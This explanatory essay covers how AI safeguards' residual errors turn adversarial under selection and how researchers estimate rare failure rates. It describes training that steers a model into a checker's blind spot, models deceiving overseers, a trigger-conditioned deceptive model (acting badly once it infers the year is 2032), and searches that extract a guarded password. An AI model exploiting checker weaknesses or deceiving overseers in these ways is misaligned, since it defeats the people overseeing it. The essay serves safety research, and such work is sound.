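# Adversarial and Incidental Residual Errors in AI Safety Methods

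## Two ways a safety method's remaining errors come to matter

Developers of AI systems use many methods to keep a model from doing harm. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training to make the answers people would prefer more likely. A filter blocks dangerous outputs. Testers look for flaws before release, and human reviewers check some of what the model does afterwards. Any such method in operation is a safeguard, and every safeguard still gets some cases wrong after its developers have built and tested it. These cases are its residual errors, such as an answer that the reward model overrates or a dangerous reply that the filter misses.

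Developers usually summarize residual errors as an error rate, the share of cases the safeguard gets wrong. Suppose a checker reads every output of an AI model and blocks the harmful ones, and its developers have established that in ordinary use it wrongly passes one harmful output for every million outputs of any kind. A service producing a million outputs a day would then let through about one harmful output a day. How well that figure describes the danger depends on whether harmful outputs get past the checker by chance or because something is steering them toward its errors.

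### An error rate belongs to a distribution of cases

An error rate is meaningful only for a given distribution, meaning which cases occur and how often. A fault in Intel's Pentium processor shows how much the choice of distribution matters. In 1994 users learned that the chip sometimes divided wrongly. Five entries were missing from a table it used for division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?*. Intel put the chance of an error at one in 9 billion divisions and estimated that an average user would encounter one every 27,000 years.

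Intel calculated its error rate by assuming that every pattern of bits was equally likely to appear in a division. IBM Research (1994) objected that people do not divide random bits. The fault can occur only when the divisor has a long run of 1s in its binary form, and ordinary arithmetic on dollars and cents produces such divisors fairly often. For example, subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 displays 3, but the stored number differs very slightly from 3 and contains a long run of 1s. For this kind of work, IBM estimated one error in 100 million divisions, about ninety times Intel's rate, or one error every 24 days. Most of the drop from Intel's 27,000 years to 24 days comes from IBM's assumption that a spreadsheet user performs 4.2 million divisions a day, where Intel assumed 1,000.

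IBM made a competing chip and had reasons to find the fault serious, but Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, independently reached a similar conclusion. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that his rates ranged from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. All these numbers describe the same chip. Similarly, the same checker might have an error rate of one in a million in ordinary use and one in ten thousand for legal questions or for Finnish.

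General-purpose AI makes the problem worse because nobody can list every possible case. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the inputs and outputs of capable systems are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can establish the denominator of a failure rate. He also argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures.

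### Incidental and adversarial errors

A residual error is adversarial when a system reaches it because something, such as a model, a training process or a person, favours cases the safeguard gets wrong. It is incidental when the system reaches it without anything favouring it for being an error.

A change in the kind of work can greatly raise an error rate without anything pushing towards the errors, and the words "because it is an error" keep such cases from counting as adversarial. The spreadsheet user in IBM's analysis meets the Pentium fault ninety times as often per division as the hypothetical user in Intel's, but the errors are still incidental because the user wants the right quotient and has no use for a wrong one.

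An adversarial error does not require malice. Suppose the one-in-a-million checker misreads harmful instructions when they are in a table. If a user asks for a table, the model happens to fill it with something harmful, and the checker passes it, the error is incidental. Now suppose the developers train the model with the checker's verdict as part of the reward. Harmful answers lose reward in prose but keep it in tables, so training reinforces the harmful tables. Nobody intended this, and the model need not know that a checker exists, but the errors are now adversarial. They would also be adversarial if a model with its own aim had discovered the weakness and used tables on purpose. The blind spot is the same in all three cases. The one-in-a-million rate is still correct for ordinary use, but in the last two cases it no longer describes the outputs the checker receives.

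In *Bug Attacks*, Biham, Carmeli and Shamir consider a starker case in hardware, a processor that multiplies a single pair of numbers wrongly. A 64-bit multiplier has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, and most of them will never come up on any machine, so the fault is unlikely to matter by accident. But someone who knows the pair can choose inputs that make the processor multiply it, and several widely used encryption schemes would then leak their secret key, in some cases after one well-chosen message. The three knew of no such attack in practice, so the paper shows that one is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

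### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security has worked with this distinction for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham set out to explain why cryptographic protocols are so often broken. These protocols are short exchanges, typically of two to five messages, that computers use to identify users and authenticate payments. They are hard to get right despite their size because they run over a network where an opponent may read, alter and replay messages at will. In effect, the programmer is working with a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with the more common task of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong without anyone intending it.

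One of their cases comes from a large British bank. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could work while the mainframes were busy overnight, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine found that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. Years of normal use would hardly have revealed the flaw, because an honest customer's card does not combine a stranger's account number with its owner's PIN. The thief could repeat the trick whenever he liked, and he taught it to others.

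Experts did not reliably find such flaws either. A flaw in a protocol by Denning and Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years, and one in a protocol that Needham himself had helped design went unnoticed for seventeen.

In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, the security writer Schneier (1999) distinguished safety engineering, which deals with random faults, from security engineering, which deals with an intelligent adversary who forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way. His conclusion that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw is too strong, since a test can find one by chance, but he was right that a product may do everything its users ask of it and still be insecure. In a later essay, Schneier (2003) used the example of a town that can work out how many fire stations it needs for accidental fires, but where an arsonist can set more fires than those stations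 can handle. He still thought the defences were largely the same in both cases. For example, isolating parts of a system limits the damage whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

### The same contrast in machine learning

A search can find errors in a trained classifier that random testing misses. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a task simple enough that they could sample its cases perfectly. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a neural network must tell which sphere a point is on. They tested a trained network on 20 million random points and saw no errors. They then found errors by starting from random points and moving step by step along the same sphere, each time in the direction that made the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, the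 average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

So the size of the set of errors and its distance from a typical case are separate quantities, and both can be small together. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit for the inner sphere. If a classifier gets a share *μ* of its points wrong, in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

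Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *μ*) / √*n*,

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the checker's one in a million and 500 dimensions this comes to about 0.21. The proof covers spheres and not language, and the effect depends on high dimension: below 100 dimensions the same search found nothing. A simpler network with enough training data had no errors to find. Still, the result disposes of the idea that errors too rare to sample must be hard to reach.

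Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a filter to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. They tested it on about 100,000 passages from the ordinary source, and it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. They also paid contractors to write passages with injuries that the filter would pass. The contractors could see the filter's score as they wrote, and they took 20 minutes on average to find such a passage, or 13 with a tool that suggested word changes.

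The researchers then retrained the filter on errors found this way, and the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The miss count on ordinary data stayed at two in 2,447, so the ordinary error rate did not reflect the filter's improvement against people looking for errors. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, because the filter was much stricter in the ordinary test than when contractors were collecting examples for training, and a stricter setting should be harder to beat.

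### Mistakes and misalignment

Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a related division. It groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. Two of the groups are misuse by a person and structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The plan divides the remaining risks by what the AI knows.

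A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that its outputs will have consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by confidently giving an answer that it knows is false but that will survive human scrutiny.

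Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense. They ask whether the harm had an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not describe that factor. By this test, a loan model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, even though it has no plan. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody had told the system about the funeral.

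For mistakes, they list four remedies: making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, passing its actions through a shield that verifies they are safe, and deploying it in stages. They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, partly because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, and partly because defences built to stop an adversary should also stop accidents.

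For misalignment they propose two lines of defence. The first is to train a model to pursue the intended goal, using AI to help human judges find flaws in its outputs and searching for training cases that cause failures. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, in case that training fails, by restricting its access and monitoring it. A red team (people playing the attacker) then makes the model try to cause harm and sees how far it gets.

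One of these remedies, greater capability, reduces mistakes, but Shah and colleagues also count it among the factors that could produce a model that deceives its overseers. A developer who misjudges which problem is present could therefore make that problem worse.

Shah and colleagues divide their areas by what the AI knows about the harm, whereas an error is incidental or adversarial according to what brought the output to the safeguard's weak spot. The two divisions therefore do not match. A misaligned model that has never considered the checker may get past it by luck, which is an incidental error. A person can also steer a well-meaning model into the checker's weak spot, which is an adversarial error without misalignment. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and do not cover everything.

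### Conditions to examine

The cases so far suggest four conditions that may bear on whether a small measured rate still describes the risk.

- Something gains from the error. The bank thief got money, and the table-writing model in the example got reward. The spreadsheet user got nothing.
- Something knows where the error is, or learns it. The attacker in *Bug Attacks* must know which two numbers the chip multiplies wrongly. The contractors began without that kind of knowledge and picked it up from the filter's score.
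- Pressure is aimed at the error. Someone searches for it, or a training process keeps strengthening whatever gets through.
- The error is within reach, and it works again. The thief's trick worked on every cash machine the bank ran this way, until the bank moved to fully online processing.

Either of these conditions can hold without the other. Training can push a model towards the checker's blind spot even if the model has no representation of the checker, and a model might represent the blind spot but have no incentive to exploit it.

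## How often errors are reached by chance

When nothing favours the errors, the risk depends on the error rate *p* and the number of uses *n*. The expected number of errors is *np*. If the uses are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every use goes well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one error is therefore

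1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup>. The checker that wrongly passes one harmful output in every million outputs gives these figures:

| Outputs checked | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

At an error rate of one in a million, a million uses have a 63% chance of at least one error and a 26% chance of two or more.

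Whether errors are independent affects the chance of at least one error but not the expected number of errors. If the million uses consist of 1,000 different prompts, each sent 1,000 times, and the model always answers the same prompt the same way, the expected number is still one. The chance of at least one error drops to about 0.1%, but any error that occurs is repeated 1,000 times.

### When rare errors are tolerable

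If the harm from each error is small and reversible, the expected number of errors is the figure to watch. A service with a billion outputs a year and a one-in-a-million error rate will produce about 1,000 bad replies annually. If a bad reply is a rude joke or a wrong recipe, users can complain, the company can correct the mistake, and most people would accept the rate.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers the objection that approximate alignment is good enough in practice, and grants that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. Großmann replies that small failure rates add up over millions of uses, and that one failure can spread, for instance if a system can copy itself. The product *np* includes only the first errors, not what they cause.

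In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur. By this definition, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has done something undesirable but not catastrophic. For catastrophic behaviour, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one error across all uses. To keep that chance below 1% over *n* uses, the chance of an error on each use, *p*, must be below about 0.01/*n*. For a billion uses, that is one in 100 billion.

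Random errors can cause disaster when a system is used very often and a single wrong step does the damage. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent that deletes a production database or makes an irreversible payment. They point out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. Deleting a database can take one command, which counts against ARC's view that catastrophic actions are too complex for AI systems to reach at random.

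Training does not reliably remove rare errors, because a model is usually used many more times after release than during training. A model that fails on average once in 10 million uses has about a 10% chance of failing during a million uses in training. Over 100 million uses after release, it should fail about ten times.

### What a clean test shows

Testers often run a model a few thousand times, see no failure and report a rate of zero. What they have established is an upper limit. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would still have had a 5% chance of happening. For 2,000 trials, it solves

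(1 − *p*)<sup>2,000</sup> = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.15%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A safeguard with an error rate of 0.15% would make 1,500 errors in a million uses, and the clean test does not rule that out. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. To measure a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10%, they would need to see around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million trials.

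Published evaluations are far smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) collect several examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's completions from 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them, a sample large enough to measure a rate of that size. A study of training against scheming reported no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini, which puts the upper limit on the rate of that misbehaviour at about 0.11%.

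Reichherzer and colleagues show in a small coding task that a test with no failures can miss a difference between two models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to compare two secret tokens with a function that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality check, because the check's running time can leak information about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically both have no failures in 2,000 runs each, so a test of that size is too small to determine whether the fine-tuning helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to establish that it had.

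### Extrapolating from the tail

One way to do better is to use near misses. Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a method that forecasts the worst cases in a large deployment from the highest-risk cases in a small test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how it works.

Testers first give each prompt a score of −log(−log *q*), where *q* is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on that prompt. The score rises with *q*. They keep the highest few scores, usually ten, and for each one calculate the share of test prompts that scored at least as high. They then plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed.

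Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts the one-in-a-thousand score at −2.5, which corresponds to a *q* of about five in a million, and that the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold drop in the share of prompts. At one prompt in a million, the score should then be −1, or a *q* of about 7%. So even when the unwanted behaviour would almost certainly never appear in a test, the results can be used to predict that deployment will include prompts on which it is fairly likely. By the same formula as before, however, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million prompts will exceed the forecast one-in-a-million score.

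The method requires the tail of the distribution to follow a straight line on this plot and the test to contain every kind of prompt that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, when the tail is well-behaved, the forecast tends to be too high, which is safer than too low, at nearly any setting a tester would choose. The forecast can be too low when the test misses a rare but dangerous kind of prompt.

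In one experiment, a language model's instructions contained a password and an order never to reveal it. Most prompts were harmless, but a few came from a search for wording that would extract the password. A small test set usually contained none of these few, while the deployment set contained about three on average. A line fitted to the scores of the harmless prompts cannot be used to predict the scores of the prompts designed to extract the password.

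To fix this, they fine-tuned the model to minimize the error in forecasting its failures. At first this often made models more predictable by making them worse. They then blocked the parts of each update that would raise the risk on any task, and the forecasts improved substantially without loss of ability on the main task. They showed this only for the password game and a small navigation game. In a million real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied greatly with the score and the size of the test, so a correction that works for one score may not work for another.

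### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling from an altered distribution that produces more of them, then weighting the results to correct for the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a case *x* under the distribution of interest, and let *q*(*x*) be its probability under the altered one. Testers sample cases from *q* and score each failure as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each success as zero. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, provided *q* can produce every failure that *p* can.

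For example, if the altered distribution makes every failure 100,000 times as likely, a failure that normally happens once in a million runs will happen once in ten. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 will be failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the original rate of one in a million. Direct sampling would probably have needed a million runs to find one failure.

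In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied this to harmful answers by creating unsafe versions of the model under test. On benchmarks for misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

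A language model can fail in many ways, and the altered model has to make all the likely ones more common by roughly similar factors. If it rarely produces a kind of failure that is fairly common in the original model, most batches of samples will contain no failures of that kind, and their estimates will be too low. Occasionally a batch will contain one such failure with a very large weight, and its estimate will be far too high.

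Yang and colleagues tried to control this with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. An event that almost never happens provides no useful training signal, so they use a smooth substitute score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original at each token (a word or piece of a word), and it grows when a few samples start to dominate the total sample weight.

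The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. They used more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, chosen so that they could establish the true rates separately. In the family of events whose rates were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for probabilities between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, after accounting for the training of the copy.

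With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates fell on average within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, which a clean test of 2,000 runs cannot do, though it would be poor for a common event. The models are small by current standards because checking the estimates took so much sampling.

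Schwarzer and Niekum raise a more basic difficulty. To build a good altered distribution, testers generally need to know where the failures are, which is much of what they are trying to find out. The method also produces failures on purpose, which may be unacceptable if they do real damage during testing.

### Amplifying a failure and correcting back

Fine-tuning that suppresses a failure leaves behind a record of how to bring it back. Reichherzer and colleagues use this in their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate. They compare the model's probabilities for each next token before and after fine-tuning, and define a family of models by

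log *p*<sub>α</sub> = log *p*<sub>before</sub> + α (log *p*<sub>before</sub> − log *p*<sub>after</sub>) − constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, and the failure becomes more common.

Amplification has to produce enough failures to count without making nearly every run fail. If nearly every run fails, the curve flattens and no longer shows how the failure rate falls at lower amplification. Between these extremes, the logarithm of the failure rate often follows a nearly straight line.

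To find this stretch without labelling any runs as failures, the researchers measure the KL divergence from the original model at each level of α. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In six fine-tuned versions of the same model, the failure rate rose with this divergence in nearly the same way over about four powers of ten, so the researchers can use the divergence in place of the failure rate to choose where to measure. In the secret-token task, they chose α = 4.5 after a scan with 128 runs per level.

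They then spend all their labelled runs at that level. In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed, a rate of about 12%. To follow the line back down they also need its slope, and they can get it from the same 124 failures. The overall failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of those answers change with α. The model's own token probabilities supply this for each answer. With a slope *s*, the estimate at any other level β is

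*P*(β) = *P*(4.5) × e<sup>*s*(β − 4.5)</sup>.

For 37 of 41 test targets, the estimated rate was within a factor of three of the rate found by separate direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000.

The correction assumes that the slope at the amplified level holds down to the fine-tuned model, and no calculation at the amplified level can guarantee that. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore also used importance sampling on the same batch of failures. It was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure always takes the same form. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and amplification did not always reproduce all of them. For these, importance sampling was sometimes far off where extrapolation was not. The method also requires both versions of the model and their full token probabilities, which developers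 have but outside testers of a closed model usually do not.

None of these experiments comes near the one-in-100-billion rate that a billion uses would require if a single failure were unacceptable.

### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling and amplification both have to produce failures before they can estimate a failure rate. ARC proposed to estimate the rate from a network's internals, even when nobody can find an input that makes it fail. Its example is a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too large at once. If researchers could find the features inside the model that drive each measurement, and each feature were active 1% of the time, they could estimate the chance of all 20 together as (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is too low to measure by sampling.

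ARC's *Competing with sampling* compares how many samples two methods need in a simpler case. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three rates and multiply them to get 10<sup>−18</sup>. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. Multiplying the rates assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

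ARC suggested applying the idea to a real network by starting with a probability distribution over inputs and estimating how each layer transforms it. The distribution at the last layer gives a probability for the catastrophic output. In ARC's experiments at the time, this approach had not beaten importance sampling. ARC also considered the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed, because each step discards information about how the network computed earlier values. For instance, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, compute it again in the next, and output 1 if the two agree. They always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips will estimate a 50% chance that the output is 1.

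ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* directly compares methods for estimating low probabilities on small language models with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular token, chosen at random, as the most likely next one. The researchers used eight kinds of random input, with 256 target tokens for each, and true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost never have produced the event.

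Two forms of importance sampling did best. The best method based on the model's internals came next, ahead of direct sampling. It split the model's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent, so each sample's first part could be combined with every sample's second part, turning a thousand real samples into a million artificial ones.

ARC nevertheless preferred methods that examine a model's internals, because importance sampling does not work whenever the inputs that cause failure are too hard to find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function's outputs as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example closer to the safety concern, a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032.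 Testers may be unable to write fake news articles convincing enough to trigger the change, but examining the model's internals might reveal the branch that checks the date.

The work has since moved to simpler networks, where it has had more success. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic layered networks with random, untrained weights. They calculate how each layer changes the averages of the values passing through it, how those values vary together, and how their distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of their method had around 10 to 100 times lower squared error than direct sampling for the same amount of computation.

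The advantage of Wu and colleagues' method, which runs no samples through the network, was especially clear for rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Direct sampling with the same compute does worse than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues have shown this advantage only for untrained networks.

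Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and they expect that a method for trained networks will need a record of how training shaped them. When ARC announced a public contest to improve these estimates, it acknowledged that the problem is challenging even for tiny trained networks, and that its methods for random networks break down as the number of layers grows. The contest has confirmed the difficulty with depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase, which used networks 32 layers deep, tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organizers halved the depth and quadrupled the width to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

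In a personal overview published by ARC, one of its researchers writes that there is still no general way to identify the structure that training adds to a network. The researcher knows of no non-trivial case of this problem that ARC fully understands. The researcher adds that there is no way yet to handle the inputs that real users send, since most of the results concern inputs from a simple mathematical distribution.

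### A fixed model and a stated distribution

All these methods estimate a rate for one model on one distribution of cases. If the developer trains the model further, the rate can change and has to be estimated again. The distribution also differs between methods. Angell, Yang and their colleagues estimate how often a model fails when it answers the same prompt many times, while Jones and colleagues forecast its behavior across many different prompts. A low failure rate on one prompt is little evidence of a low rate on another, and a forecast across prompts holds only if users send the kinds of prompt that the testers sampled.

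Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is that they can become much larger if the distribution changes. An audience member asked why, in that case, a probability measured on an ordinary distribution should represent the dangerous one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training faces the same problem, because testers have to come up with plausible situations to train against, but he was not sure that this was a good answer. Someone later asked how testers could find a distribution that includes the dangerous cases. He answered that they could randomize details in the fake news articles, in the hope that at least some versions would convince the model. ARC accepts that widening the distribution will not catch every case, because a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that the testers cannot construct.

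A small change in the mix of cases can make a model's failure rate far higher than a careful estimate. A model might fail once in a billion uses on the distribution its developers tested. If one use in a thousand comes instead from a group of cases where it fails once in a hundred, the overall rate is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the estimate. This assumes users meet those cases by accident. A person or a training process that favours them can make them far more common than one in a thousand.

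## How search reaches errors that chance would miss

A measured error rate determines how much selection is needed to reach the errors, though it no longer describes the risk once something selects for them. The selection needed grows only with the logarithm of one divided by the error rate.

### Bits of selection

Suppose someone discards half of a model's outputs, weighted by how likely each one is, and keeps the rest. That is one bit of selection. A second bit halves what remains, and after *b* bits the share left is 1/2<sup>*b*</sup>. To narrow the outputs down to nothing but errors, when errors have a rate of *p*, takes

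log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits.

For the checker's error rate of one in a million, this is about 20 bits. A rate of one in a billion takes about 30 bits, and one in 100 billion takes between 36 and 37. Cutting a safeguard's accidental errors by a factor of a thousand therefore adds only about ten bits to what a search must supply.

The number of tries needed for each bit depends on how the search works. Someone who draws random samples and sees only whether each one succeeded has to double the number of samples for every extra bit, so 20 bits take about a million samples. Feedback along the way can greatly reduce that number. For example, a lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 60 tries are enough, even though a random guess still has only a one-in-a-million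 chance of opening the lock.

### Two limits on the new error probability

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours some outputs over others, compared with a starting distribution. Let *p* be the probability of an error under the starting distribution and *q* its probability after optimization. The largest possible *q* depends on what is known about the pressure.

Suppose first that no output becomes more than *M* times likelier. The probability of an error is the sum of the probabilities of all the erroneous outputs, and each of these has grown by a factor of *M* at most. So

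*q* ≤ *Mp*.

Developers more often track the KL divergence, *K*. They calculate it by taking the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, then averaging these logarithms over outputs drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, *K* is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Because *K* is an average of logarithms, it can stay modest even when some outputs become hundreds of thousands of times more likely.

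The limit on *q* comes from sorting all outputs into two bins, errors and everything else. Merging outputs into bins can never raise the KL divergence, so

*K* ≥ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The right-hand side equals *q* ln(1/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1/(1 − *p*)) − *H*(*q*), where *H*(*q*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *q*. The entropy is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin, and the middle term is never negative. Dropping the middle term and replacing the entropy with ln 2 leaves *K* ≥ *q* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2, or

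*q* ≤ (*K* + ln 2) / ln(1/*p*).

The denominator is the earlier number of bits converted to nats, which is 13.8 for one in a million. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same inequality in the other direction, to work out how far training must move a model before it reliably gives an answer it originally found once in *N* attempts. They conclude that the required divergence grows with ln *N*.

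A lower error rate helps much less under the KL limit than under the ratio limit. If the rate falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the ratio limit falls by a factor of a thousand. With *K* at 5.9 nats, the KL limit falls only from 48% to 32%.

### The best of 1,000 samples

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return an error only if the model has written at least one. If each answer has probability *p* of being an error, the chance of at least one error among *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most *np*. In the worst case, where the reward model ranks every error above every good answer, taking 1,000 samples raises a one-in-a-million error rate to almost 0.1%, about a thousand times the original rate.

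*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities, assuming no two answers have the same score. Let *F* be the chance that a random answer scores no higher than a particular one, and *G* the chance that it scores lower. The system returns that particular answer with probability *F*<sup>*n*</sup> − *G*<sup>*n*</sup>. The answer's original probability was *F* − *G*, and since *F* and *G* are at most 1, *F*<sup>*n*</sup> − *G*<sup>*n*</sup> is at most *n*(*F* − *G*). Best-of-*n* therefore obeys the ratio limit with *M* = *n*.

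Researchers commonly estimate the KL divergence between best-of-*n* sampling and the original model as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many samples the system draws. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely comes up twice, as with long pieces of text.

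A different policy (a rule for choosing outputs) with the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats produces an error 47.8% of the time, nearly 500 times as often as the best of 1,000 samples can. It chooses among the errors in their original proportions and otherwise behaves like the original model. Each error is about 478,000 times as likely as before, so the errors contribute 0.478 × ln 478,000, or about 6.25 nats, to the divergence. The other outputs are roughly half as likely as before and subtract about 0.34 nats.

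The table gives the limits for an error that originally occurs once in a million outputs. The last column uses the KL formula derived above.

| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest error rate for best-of-*n* | KL limit for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 81% |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 63% | 98% |

Other measures of divergence lie between these extremes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for best-of-*n* on the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and puts more weight on large ratios as its order parameter rises. The limit at order 2 implies that the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new outputs, is at most about 500 for the best of 1,000. Under any policy that meets this condition, an error that originally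 had a one-in-a-million chance occurs at most 2.2% of the time. As the order rises further, the limit approaches ln *n*, which is equivalent to limiting the ratio itself to *n*. Limiting the largest ratios therefore gives a much stronger guarantee against rare errors than limiting the average logarithm.

All these figures are upper bounds, because the divergence measures how much pressure was applied but not which behaviors it favored. Fine-tuning a model to answer only in Finnish, for example, moves it many nats from where it started without necessarily making any particular error more likely.

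Selection can favour a checker's errors even with very few samples. Rao and colleagues studied a common way of training models on mathematics, in which a model attempts a problem several times and an automatic verifier checks each solution. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 1% of incorrect solutions. With this verifier, about 1% of the solutions that pass are wrong if the model solves the problem half the time, but about half are wrong if the model solves it only 1% of the time.

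Human experts checked solutions that had passed and found that 28% were wrong on problems where the model got a pass within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Of two language models judging the same solutions, one found about half as many mistakes as the experts and the other about a quarter. Problems that take more attempts are harder, and may also be harder to verify, so selection may not explain the whole rise.

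### What a KL penalty leaves open

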